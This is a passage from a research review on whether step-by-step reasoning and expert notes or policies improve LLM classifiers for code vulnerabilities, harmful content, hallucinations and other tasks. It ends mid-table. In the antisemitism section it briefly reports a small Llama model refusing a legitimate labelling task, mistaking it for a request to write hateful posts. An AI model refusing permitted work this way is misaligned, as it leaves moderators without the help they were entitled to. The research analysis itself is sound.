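Code is harder for models to follow across a whole project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) attributes 15% of the false alarms from one tool, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to missed branches or incorrectly traced data.

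Models' improved ability to read code hasn't made expert notes much more useful. Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat 187 pairs from PrimeVul and always asked it to reason step by step. Adding a static analyser's accurate notes about which checks were present or missing raised accuracy by 2 points (95% interval −3 to +7). Notes limited to the operations that the repair changed raised it by 6 points (−1 to +12), but selecting those notes requires already knowing the repair.

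In their pilot study of 30 pairs, the model got 10 pairs right with plain step-by-step reasoning, 11 with the notes, and 5 or 6 when it had to work through the notes as a checklist. After dealing with each item on the checklist, it was more likely to call the function safe. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a procedure can narrow a model's attention as well as guide it.

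Built-in reasoning mainly made DeepSeek's model more likely to flag functions as vulnerable, including repaired ones. Turning it on raised the share of vulnerable functions flagged from 45% to 78%, and the share of repaired functions flagged from about 27% to at least 60%. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the model tells vulnerable functions from repaired ones, didn't grow.

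Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, compared two prompts on ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. One prompt asked whether the code had a vulnerability, and the other added a smaller piece of knowledge, the type of flaw to look for. Both asked for an explanation. On 114 real code pairs, naming the type raised the number of correct labels from 1,172 to 1,222 out of 2,280 (51.4% to 53.6%).

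The hint improved the explanations more. The share of correct labels attributed to the wrong cause fell from 34.6% to 26.1%, which matters to whoever has to repair the code. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a function vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the faulty one as good practice.

Lu and colleagues tested models on 100 synthetic programs, using a stricter F1 score that counts a detected flaw only if the explanation is also right. Naming the type of flaw in the prompt raised this score from 69 to 96 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 69 to 93 for Grok 4, but lowered it from 20 to 5 for the small Qwen2.5-7B. On real code, the leading models scored between about 29 and 50 whichever prompt they received, so the hint's benefit on simple programs is a poor guide to its benefit on real ones.

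The best recent evidence for expert methods comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026), which reports results for a plain language model and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Neuro-symbolic methods combine a language model with formal rules or logic, so the gains can't be credited to the prompt alone. The false positive rates below are estimates from the published averages:

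| Flaw and system | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked copy size, Claude Code | 65% → 70% | 57% → 65% | 26% → 25% |
| Unchecked copy size, Codex | 61% → 68% | 54% → 60% | 30% → 23% |
| Unchecked copy size, plain model | 62% → 64% | 58% → 67% | 33% → 39% |
| Use of released memory, Claude Code | 71% → 73% | 44% → 55% | 7% → 13% |
| Use of released memory, Codex | 67% → 72% | 32% → 49% | 4% → 10% |
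| Null pointer, Claude Code | 58% → 62% | 68% → 81% | 53% → 61% |

For unchecked copy sizes, both agents found more flaws without raising more false alarms, so they got better at the task. In the other rows, false alarms also rose, but recall rose by more. The test sets contain only 116 to 183 items each, so a gain of a few points is uncertain.

*QuiLL* (2025) also reports that prompts asking for structured reasoning increased correct predictions by roughly 6 to 10% on average. The average combines results from a chain-of-thought prompt and two more structured ones, so it provides little evidence about the difference between generic and expert prompts.

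None of these experiments repeats Nong and colleagues' comparison on a current model, so any trend is rough. The large gap in F1 has probably disappeared, because it arose from GPT-3.5 flagging very little code, and newer models flag far more without help. The gap in accuracy on real code was about 1 point for GPT-3.5 and is about 2 points in the tests by Lu and colleagues and by Liu and Gao, so it has not clearly grown or vanished. Stronger models than these might use the notes better.

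Differences this small can also change from run to run. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* describes models that find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next. The 50 flaws in the study were chosen because models did not detect them reliably.

### When the expert notes are wrong

Static analysers make mistakes, so a prompt built on their output can contain false information. Liu and Gao wrote two kinds of false note, false assurances and false alarms, and compared each with true notes about the same operations. For `sales_in`, a false assurance would be a note that an earlier line limits `month` to 11. A false alarm would be a note that this limit is missing from the repaired version.

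False assurances cut deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%, and four of seven other models lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on repaired functions, and for deepseek-chat they raised it from 67% to 79%. The alarm apparently prompted the model to search for the check, which it then found, whereas an assurance does not prompt that search.

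Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably solve this problem. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate request, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances by 12 points (p = 0.002), without reducing accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

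## Harmful content and hallucination detection at low false-alarm rates

Security reviewers can tolerate some false alarms, but far fewer are acceptable in a filter that checks every message to a chatbot. With a 10% false-alarm rate, such a filter would block one in ten harmless messages. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a filter built for one local language setting, reports that false alarms in real use can badly degrade the service and raise maintenance costs.

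Operators of harmful-content filters tend to fix the false positive rate first, often at 1% or lower, and then measure how much harmful content the filter still catches. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning this way in *Reasoning's Razor* and found that it usually raised accuracy but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate.

### Two tasks, with reasoning on and off

One task, tested on nine datasets, was to decide whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply was unsafe. The other, tested on six, was hallucination detection. Given a question, a source text and an answer, the model had to decide whether the source supported everything in the answer. An assistant that answers from a company's documents can run this check before it shows a reply, and a false alarm makes it rewrite the reply.

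The experiment covered three groups of models:

- Ordinary models without extra training: two Llama-3 and three Qwen2.5 models. The prompt asked either for the label only or for reasoning followed by the label.
- Models with built-in reasoning: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. To switch the reasoning off, the researchers started the reply with an empty thinking section.
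- Models fine-tuned for the task: a Llama-3-8B trained on safety labels with reasoning traces, and two models called Lynx, trained to detect hallucinations.

To get an adjustable threshold, Chegini and colleagues used the probabilities of the label tokens, much as in the MedGemma exam test. They wrote the opening of the label field into the reply, either straight after the prompt or after the reasoning trace, and read the probabilities of the two labels:

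> score = P("Unsafe") / (P("Unsafe") + P("Safe"))

By default, the classifier flags an item if its score is above 0.5. To cap the false positive rate at 1%, an evaluator ranks the harmless test items by score and sets the threshold so that at most 1% of them, or ten in 1,000, score above it. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is the share of harmful items that score above this threshold.

### Higher accuracy, lower recall

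For the fine-tuned safety classifier, the averages over the nine datasets were:

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, both versions of the classifier flag about 990 of the 99,000 harmless messages. The version without reasoning catches 400 harmful messages, and the version with reasoning catches 138. Harmful messages therefore make up 29% of those flagged without reasoning and 12% of those flagged with it.

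Reasoning lowered recall at low false-alarm rates on all nine datasets, though some of the individual scores are noisy. On XSTest, for example, recall fell from 78% to zero, but that dataset seems to have only about 370 harmless items, so the threshold depends on just three or four of them.

The models without extra training followed the same pattern. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it:

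| Model | Safety: accuracy | Safety: recall at 1% | Hallucination: accuracy | Hallucination: recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | 21.7 → 3.5 | 58.0 → 55.4 | 3.0 → 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 | 67.2 → 73.1 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | 33.5 → 21.7 | 75.7 → 79.1 | 46.1 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 | 78.8 → 80.3 | 46.1 → 38.0 |
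| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 | 81.7 → 83.8 | 51.0 → 32.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 → 82.4 | 39.8 → 16.1 | 83.1 → 85.7 | 54.4 → 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.9 → 80.2 | 39.9 → 22.3 | 81.4 → 85.0 | 51.3 → 35.0 |

Reasoning raised Lynx-8B's accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 11.1 points. It raised Lynx-70B's accuracy by 10.1 points and lowered its recall by 3.3, although the model's published recalls on one dataset are identical to Lynx-8B's, probably because of a copying error. Reasoning lowered recall at this false-alarm rate in all 19 comparisons.

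The gains in accuracy are less consistent. On safety, reasoning changed the accuracy of most of the untrained models by no more than 2.5 points in either direction, much like the small average gains in ordinary text classification. The exception is Llama-3-1B, which gained 11.3 points, but this doesn't mean it got better at recognising unsafe text. Its recall was lower with reasoning at every false positive rate tested, from 1% to 15%. The model ranked the texts better without reasoning, but its accuracy was lower because 0.5 was a poor threshold for separating them.

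The fine-tuned safety classifier scored a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one 88.4% of the time without reasoning and 85.5% of the time with it. Here too, moving the threshold may therefore recover some of the accuracy that reasoning seemed to add.

### Why wrong answers look certain

The fine-tuned classifier scored most items below 0.1 or above 0.9 when it used reasoning, including items it got wrong. It scored many more between 0.3 and 0.7 without reasoning.

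Extreme scores are a problem only when mistakes score as high as correct answers, because a threshold depends only on the order of the items. Suppose a harmful message scores 0.90 without reasoning and a harmless one scores 0.60, so a threshold of 0.80 separates them. If both score 0.99 after reasoning, the operator has to flag both or neither.

To see how the scores reach these values, Chegini and colleagues cut traces off after each token and measured the label probabilities at that point. For one harmless message, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% over the trace. Averaged over all the false alarms, it rose steadily towards certainty. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because false alarms are by definition items whose score ended above 0.5. Some rise was therefore likely. The comparison of the two sets of scores doesn't have this problem.

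A likely explanation is that the label after a trace mostly repeats the trace's conclusion. Once the model has written that a message asks for help with a crime, "Unsafe" is almost the only word that fits. The label's probability then measures how clearly the trace ended and gives little information about whether another trace would have reached a different conclusion.

If so, sampling several traces and counting the votes might recover the uncertainty, though other experiments make this look less promising. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) resampled the traces of a filter for text and images, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied a related decision, whether a model refuses a request. After the first fifth of a trace, repeated continuations nearly always led to the same decision.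 Votes that rarely split give an operator little information about which labels are doubtful.

Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found something similar on questions where human annotators legitimately disagree. The reasoning trace had a growing influence on which answer ranked first, but the model's prior tendencies largely determined how it spread probability over the other answers. Long reasoning is therefore good for choosing the top answer but poor at showing when the choice is close.

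Filters that label content without reasoning first can also be overconfident, so removing the reasoning trace does not guarantee usable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, a strong direct classifier, was wrong with more than 90% confidence much more often than the paper's own model.

### Combining the two scores

The simplest remedy Chegini and colleagues tried was to average each item's scores with and without reasoning. If two messages both score 0.99 with reasoning but 0.90 and 0.40 without it, their averages are 0.945 and 0.695, and a threshold can separate them again. The reasoning trace roughly determines which items belong at the top, and the score without reasoning orders them.

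On one set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning, and 79.2% when its scores with and without reasoning were averaged. This dataset was an exception to the general pattern because the model raised very few false alarms on it after reasoning.

On safety, the average mostly preserved the strengths of both modes without adding to them. For the five ordinary models, its accuracy was never more than a point below the better mode's. Its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate ranged from 1.3 points above the direct score's to 3.1 points below it, with the largest loss on Qwen2.5-32B. An operator who cares only about recall at that rate would therefore do better to leave the reasoning out. The average also takes slightly more compute than reasoning alone, since it requires running both modes.

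Another option is to ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100. This works badly at strict thresholds. QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% on the safety datasets was:

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence gave zero recall on five of the nine datasets without reasoning and on four with it. Models tend to choose from a few round numbers when they state their confidence. If 2% of harmless messages receive the highest number the model ever states, any threshold that flags a message also flags that 2%, so the false-alarm rate can stay under 1% only if nothing is flagged. Token probabilities vary much more finely, but their advantage nearly disappears when the model reasons, which is consistent with reasoning making them cluster together.

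The prompt's wording also matters a lot. In the table, QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning was 8.1% under the original prompt and 16.8% when the prompt also asked for a confidence score, although both figures come from token probabilities.

Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only above a stated level of certainty. With a 90% threshold, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B with reasoning and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Answering without reasoning was still better overall.

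### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A 1% limit on false alarms suits a filter that blocks customers. In triage, where staff sort cases by urgency and review whatever the classifier flags, a miss can be far worse than a false alarm.

For the fine-tuned safety classifier, the options on the same 100,000 messages are:

| Mode and threshold | Harmful messages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
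| Without reasoning, 1% | 400 | 990 |
| Without reasoning, 5% | 626 | 4,950 |
| With reasoning, 5% | 460 | 4,950 |
| With reasoning, default threshold | 769 | about 15,100 |

Without reasoning, raising the false-alarm limit from 1% to 5% catches 226 more harmful messages but adds 3,960 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Switching from there to reasoning at the default threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is about 71 times as bad. Even then, the classifier without reasoning might catch as many harmful messages at an equally loose threshold, but the published results for this model only go up to a 5% false-alarm rate.

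The five ordinary models also have results at a looser limit, a 15% false positive rate. Even at that limit, reasoning didn't improve any model's average recall on safety. Recall stayed at 78.1% for Qwen2.5-32B and fell for the other four.

Hallucination detection is different. At 15%, reasoning gave higher recall for eight of the ten models. QwQ-32B shows where the two modes cross:

| False positive rate | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
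|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| 3% | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| 5% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| 15% | 77.4% | 84.8% |

The largest gains came on questions about company finances, where QwQ-32B's recall at a 15% false-alarm rate rose from 30% to 92%, and on passages that require counting or arithmetic, where it rose from 22% to 48%. As with tumour measurements, written steps seem to help when the label depends on comparing stated facts or calculating from them. On questions about biomedical research, recall fell from 93% to 90%.

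The reversal at 1% is therefore a poor reason to avoid chain-of-thought prompting in triage, but that doesn't mean the prompting will help there. A hospital would probably start with the recall it needs, say 95%, and ask how many false alarms come with it. These results don't show that, and neither task involves deciding which patient to see first.

### What a written policy adds

The safety prompts in this experiment told the models to decide whether a text was safe, without defining "safe". Real services have a content policy, a written list of what they forbid, which is the main form of expert knowledge in moderation.

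Such a policy can help a great deal even when the prompt doesn't ask the model to reason. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested several policies on a company's moderation data, covering four kinds of forbidden content. Average F1 was 0.68 with no policy, 0.75 with a policy drafted by a model from a short description, and 0.85 with the policy written by people. Taking a majority vote over several answers added only 0.02 without a policy and about 0.04 with the human-written one.

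These averages don't show whether the gain holds under a strict limit on false alarms. *BabelSafe* (2026) gives better evidence. Its trained filter caught 49% of unsafe chatbot replies with the policy in the prompt, up from 38% without it, and the false positive rate stayed at zero to two decimal places. The filter already caught 98% of unsafe user questions without the policy, so there was little room for improvement.

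Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, crossed the policy with reasoning. They used conversations that each came with a list of custom rules, 14 on average. A rule might require a financial assistant to include a legal disclaimer, and a reply without one looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the rule. The F1 scores for Qwen3-4B, a small model with a thinking mode, were:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
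|---|---|---|
| No policy | below 6 | below 6 |
| Policy | 26.9 | 55.1 |

The interaction is somewhere between 22 and 34 points. Thinking was almost useless without the rules, but it made the rules much more useful. This is the clearest case so far of knowledge and reasoning being more effective together.

F1 overstates the improvement, however. Accuracy with the policy rose only from 63.1% to 65.0%. The scores imply that for every 100 conversations, the model caught about 15 more violations with thinking but raised about 13 more false alarms. Its false positive rate with thinking must have been at least 12%, so the result is weak evidence of how thinking would affect a filter limited to a 1% false positive rate. On a second benchmark, thinking raised F1 by about 2 points.

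Li and colleagues also tested whether the model was applying the rules. In conversations that broke a rule, they deleted only that rule from the list, so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its answer correctly in 82% of cases with thinking and 64% without. Shuffling the rules also changed fewer of its answers with thinking on. DynaGuard-8B, a filter trained to apply custom policies, answered correctly in only 36% of the deletion cases. It had apparently learned what forbidden content usually looks like and kept flagging it after the rule was deleted.

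Qwen3-4B took about 7 seconds per conversation with written reasoning and 0.2 seconds without it. To save time, Li and colleagues trained a filter that replaces the written reasoning with ten internal states. It scored 72.2% in under a second. Comparable versions scored 73.1% with written reasoning and 68.1% with none, so reasoning added about 5 points even after training on the same material.

Reasoning doesn't always help, even when a model has a policy to apply. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which covers image moderation under changing policies, models trained to think before answering had a lower average F1 than models trained to answer concisely. The difference was 4.3 points for a small model and 8.9 for a larger one.

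### Steps that tell the model what to look for

Moderators learn how to interpret posts as well as what a policy forbids. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested both kinds of knowledge on 11,315 tweets, 17% of them antisemitic. The annotators had used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which many governments have adopted but critics consider a threat to free speech.

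Referring the models to this definition made little difference for most of them. Adding the Alliance's list of examples helped most models but made two worse, and "Let's think step by step" also had mixed effects. A prompt with five guided steps worked better. The steps included looking for sarcasm, quotation and news reporting, and asking whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. With a majority vote over 30 replies, the guided steps raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 compared with "Let's think step by step". The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, rose from 0.57 to 0.66.

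Both prompts used 30 votes, so voting can't explain the difference. The guided replies were about twice as long, which might explain some of it. Patel and colleagues also designed the steps using the same dataset they tested on, which tends to inflate the gain.

Removing one step at a time showed that the steps on sarcasm, the author's purpose and the author's overall stance all helped. The step that reminded the model to apply the official definition didn't, and most models may have done slightly better without it. The policy text was in the prompt either way, but the models seem not to have routinely considered who was speaking and why unless prompted to.

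The guided steps also stopped a small Llama model from refusing the task, which it had sometimes mistaken for a request to write antisemitic posts. But even the best model isn't ready to remove posts by itself. On an earlier version of the dataset, it found 78% of the antisemitic tweets and wrongly flagged about 8% of the others.

### Giving the label first and the critique afterwards

Moderators often need an explanation for a label, for example to answer an appeal. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter filter, to give the label first and then a critique that explains it. Larger models wrote the critiques used for training, which explained the correct labels in a safety dataset. Because the label comes first, an operator who doesn't need the critique can stop there and save the computation.

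Since the filter writes its critique after the label, any improvement must come from training on critiques. Average F1 over four benchmarks was 74.8, compared with 72.3 for the same filter trained on labels alone. The advantage came from two benchmarks, ToxicChat (63.5 against 56.0) and WildGuardMix (78.7 against 73.8). The label-only version scored slightly higher on the dataset that supplied the training examples, so the critiques may mainly help the filter handle unfamiliar material.

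Wen and colleagues highlight a 16-point accuracy gain over the original Llama Guard 3 on that training dataset. Training on labels alone produced about 14 of those points, and the critiques added 2.

The average precision over all thresholds also rose, from 76.8 to 79.1, which suggests that the filter ranks texts better. The filter assigns its label probability without first writing a conclusion, so the probabilities shouldn't cluster near 0 and 1, but Wen and colleagues didn't measure recall at a fixed false positive rate. In an encouraging result from Chegini and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on labels with traces raised its recall at a 1% false positive rate by 8.2 points when it answered directly, but lowered it by 15.7 points when it reasoned first. That training included new labels as well as traces, so the traces may not have caused the gain.

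Putting the label first also makes it possible to stop a harmful reply partway through. Na built a filter that gives a probability in a single pass and ran it after each sentence of a chatbot's reply. It was about 150 times faster than a reasoning filter trained on the same examples. On complete replies, its F1 was 77.3, compared with 76.6 for the reasoning filter. The reasoning filter was 2.8 points better at judging users' requests, mostly because of requests that consisted only of an image.

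## Transfer of reasoning gains to other datasets, models and domains

Anyone who adopts a prompt because it did well in a published experiment will use it on other data, often with a newer model and sometimes in another field. Any of these changes could remove the prompt's advantage, so each needs its own test.

### Ten prompts, six question sets and six models

Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues (2023) varied the dataset and the model together in *An automatically discovered chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets*. Between February and April 2023, they tested ten prompts on six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 33 multiple-choice questions from each of six datasets. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA cover general knowledge, OpenBookQA and WorldTree cover school science, and MedQA and MedMCQA come from medical exams.

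One prompt contained only the question and its options. It didn't forbid reasoning, so it is a looser baseline than a prompt that asks for only the answer. The other nine asked for reasoning in different ways. Earlier work had found one of these through an automatic search. It begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the aim is to be certain of the answer.

The score is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with the correct answers that allows for guessing. For these questions it is close to

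> (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means every answer is right. The journal version, *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (2024), gives these averages over the six models. The table leaves out four prompts that didn't lead on any dataset:

| Prompt | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | WorldTree | MedQA | MedMCQA |
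|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.69 | **0.46** | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Automatically found | 0.72 | 0.32 | **0.74** | 0.83 | 0.23 | **0.37** |
| Rephrase the question first | **0.75** | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Spell out every step | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.67 | **0.88** | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Add facts and sub-questions | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.82 | **0.25** | 0.36 |

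Five different prompts score highest on at least one of the six datasets. "Let's think step by step" comes first on StrategyQA but ties for last on MedMCQA, where it scores below the question with no added prompt.

These rankings are very uncertain. On MedMCQA, the 95% intervals are 0.27 to 0.46 for the automatically found prompt, 0.18 to 0.37 for the bare question and 0.16 to 0.35 for "Let's think step by step". The automatically found prompt leads the bare question by 0.09, which is about 7 points of accuracy, or 13 of 198 answers. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they are about as wide as 198 independent answers would give, but the answers come from six models on the same 33 questions, and models tend to get the same questions wrong.

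The published scores allow a rough test of transfer, in which a team picks the best prompt on one of the six datasets and uses it on the other five. Averaged over the six possible starting datasets, the chosen prompt beats the bare question by 0.09 on the dataset where the team picked it and by 0.03 on the others. Picking one of the nine reasoning prompts at random would give a gain of about 0.02. Most of the chosen prompt's gain therefore disappears on the other datasets, where it does only slightly better than a random pick. Some of the gain on the first dataset was probably luck.

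Repeating the comparison across models gives almost the same result. On average, the best prompt for one model beats the bare question by 0.09 on that model and by 0.03 on the other five. The automatically found prompt raised GPT-4's score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered the score of Flan-T5, an open Google model, from 0.49 to 0.44. With the older model davinci-002, the same sentence scored 0.53 when placed after the question and 0.33 when placed before it.

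In tests by Hebenstreit and colleagues, the best reasoning prompts helped a little on average. Across all models and datasets, an automatically found prompt scored 0.53, compared with 0.49 for the question alone. The researchers conclude that gains from reasoning are robust across models and datasets, which is a stronger claim than these averages support. The average is not a reliable guide to the gain for one model on one kind of record, and all six models tested are now obsolete.

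More recent models also show large reversals between tasks. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with several ways of shortening it, including Chain-of-Draft, a prompt that limits each step to a few words. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.5% with Chain-of-Draft and 80.0% with full reasoning. Chain-of-Draft also cut the average reply from 286 tokens to 8, which is practically a direct answer. On competition mathematics, the same prompt cut the model's accuracy from 75.0% to 14.8%, a loss that testing only on common-sense questions would have missed.

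Another method, TokenSkip, removes the less important words from reasoning traces. On the mathematics problems, three Qwen models scored 34 to 37 points lower with it, while two small Llama models scored 13 to 15 points higher. TokenSkip involves more than a change of prompt, but these results suggest that a way of reasoning may not suit every family of models.

### From everyday images to medical ones

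Changing the field can reverse the effect of reasoning even when the model and prompts stay the same. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Asking Qwen3-VL to reason step by step raised its accuracy on general benchmarks, which include everyday scenes, diagrams and mathematics, but lowered it on all five medical image sets.

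The medical losses weren't peculiar to Qwen. These are the average accuracies over the five medical sets:

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |
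| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, and raised it by less than a tenth of a point in the other. Text-only models had similar losses on the 87 clinical tasks. The two models with medical training lost the most.

The model has to interpret an image and some questions have open answers, so the task isn't pure text classification. The format of the open answers may account for part of the drop. The direct prompt asked for "a single word or phrase", which is probably the format of the reference answers, while the reasoning prompt only told the model where to put its final answer. A correct but longer answer could therefore lose marks.

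Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to perception. In their account, the model first describes the image in words and then reasons mostly from that description. If it describes a faint shadow wrongly, it builds on the mistake in later steps and rarely returns to the image.

To test this, they blurred the images in one medical dataset by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell sharply with reasoning and more gradually with direct answers. Replacing the image with a black square, or removing it, also reduced accuracy more with reasoning. This fits their account, but if direct answers are still fairly accurate without the image, many of them must come from the wording of the question. At a hospital whose questions give fewer clues, the direct prompt might lose much of its advantage.

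The researchers then supplied the visual evidence in words. On SLAKE, the only one of the sets that marks the relevant region of each image, they added the coordinates of that region and a description written by a stronger model. Together with the original scores, this makes a two-by-two design:

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Direct + evidence | Reasoning + evidence | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
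| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 | +5.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0 | 68.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 | +5.5 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 85.8 | +6.4 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4 | 63.2 | 88.5 | 77.9 | +13.5 |

With the evidence, the first three models went from scoring 5 or 6 points lower with reasoning than without it to scoring 0.1 or 0.2 points higher. A lead that small is a tie, though Wu and colleagues describe the change as a reversal. The evidence stopped reasoning from hurting these models' scores but didn't make it useful. Hulu-Med still scored nearly 11 points lower with reasoning.

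The description may also have made the task much easier. If it named the organ or the abnormality, the model could often copy the answer from it instead of reasoning. A hospital wanting this benefit would need a reliable source of descriptions, because wrong regions and descriptions severely lowered accuracy with the reasoning prompt.

### Engineering questions in two languages

In *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models' answers with and without reasoning across seven industries, including aerospace, rail and electric power. They used up to 500 questions of each type per industry. "Reasoning" questions asked for every correct option in a list, with no credit for a partly correct set. "Engineering application" questions, such as diagnosing a fault, needed a written answer, which another language model graded. These questions are closer to an exam than to sorting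 maintenance reports, so the results are only indirect evidence about classification.

On the Chinese questions, the average gain was 0.028 on the first type and 0.006 on the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences between models were larger than these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.034 on the reasoning questions, and GLM-4.5 lost 0.061 on the engineering questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained 0.092 on the reasoning questions, while GPT-5 gained 0.016.

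For aerospace, there were also questions in English:

| Aerospace questions | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +0.029 | −0.029 |
| Engineering application | +0.001 | +0.033 |

The gain on reasoning questions became an equally large loss in English, where 8 of the 11 models did worse, though all 11 did better on the engineering questions. Testing a prompt on Chinese manuals would therefore have told an airline little about how it would do on English ones, even within the same industry and type of question.

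However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because for 10 of the 11 models the reasoning condition also switched on built-in reasoning or raised its level. For GPT-4.1, only the prompt changed, and its score fell by 0.033 on the Chinese engineering questions.

### How similar a worked example has to be

A worked example demonstrates a procedure, unlike a request to reason. If the model learns that procedure, the example should also help with cases that look different. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with a block-stacking puzzle. Every block starts on the table, and the model has to list the moves that build one stack in a given order. A person can do this simply by building from the bottom up.

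Their prompts ranged from very general to very specific. The accuracies on 261 puzzles were:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Worked example for any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Worked examples for any block puzzle | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Worked examples for this kind of stack only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

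GPT-4 scored 6.1% when the examples of general block puzzles gave only the solutions, and 51.3% when they also explained a method for solving any such puzzle.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only very specific prompts help much. The table supports this less strongly than they suggest, because GPT-4 kept most of its gain with the more general method and Claude did better with it than with the specific one. The evidence on stack size is stronger. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, the test puzzles had three to 20, and accuracy dropped steeply as the stacks grew, whichever prompt the model received. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be worked examples with two findings each, followed by a real record with 15.

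They also looked for the cause, using long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different single steps can occur, and all five models they checked, including GPT-4-Turbo, got every one right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions, so the researchers infer that it hadn't learned the procedure. That is plausible, though a step may be harder in the middle of a long expression than on its own.

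Legal cases can test how well a model reasons with real rules. Lawyers learn to analyse a case under four headings, known as IRAC: issue, rule, application of the rule to the facts, and conclusion. In *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios*, Kang, Qu and colleagues (2023) added the most similar available case to each prompt, along with a law student's full analysis of it. Law students then graded ChatGPT's analysis of 40 new cases.

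| Area of law | F1 without example | F1 with example |
|---|---|---|
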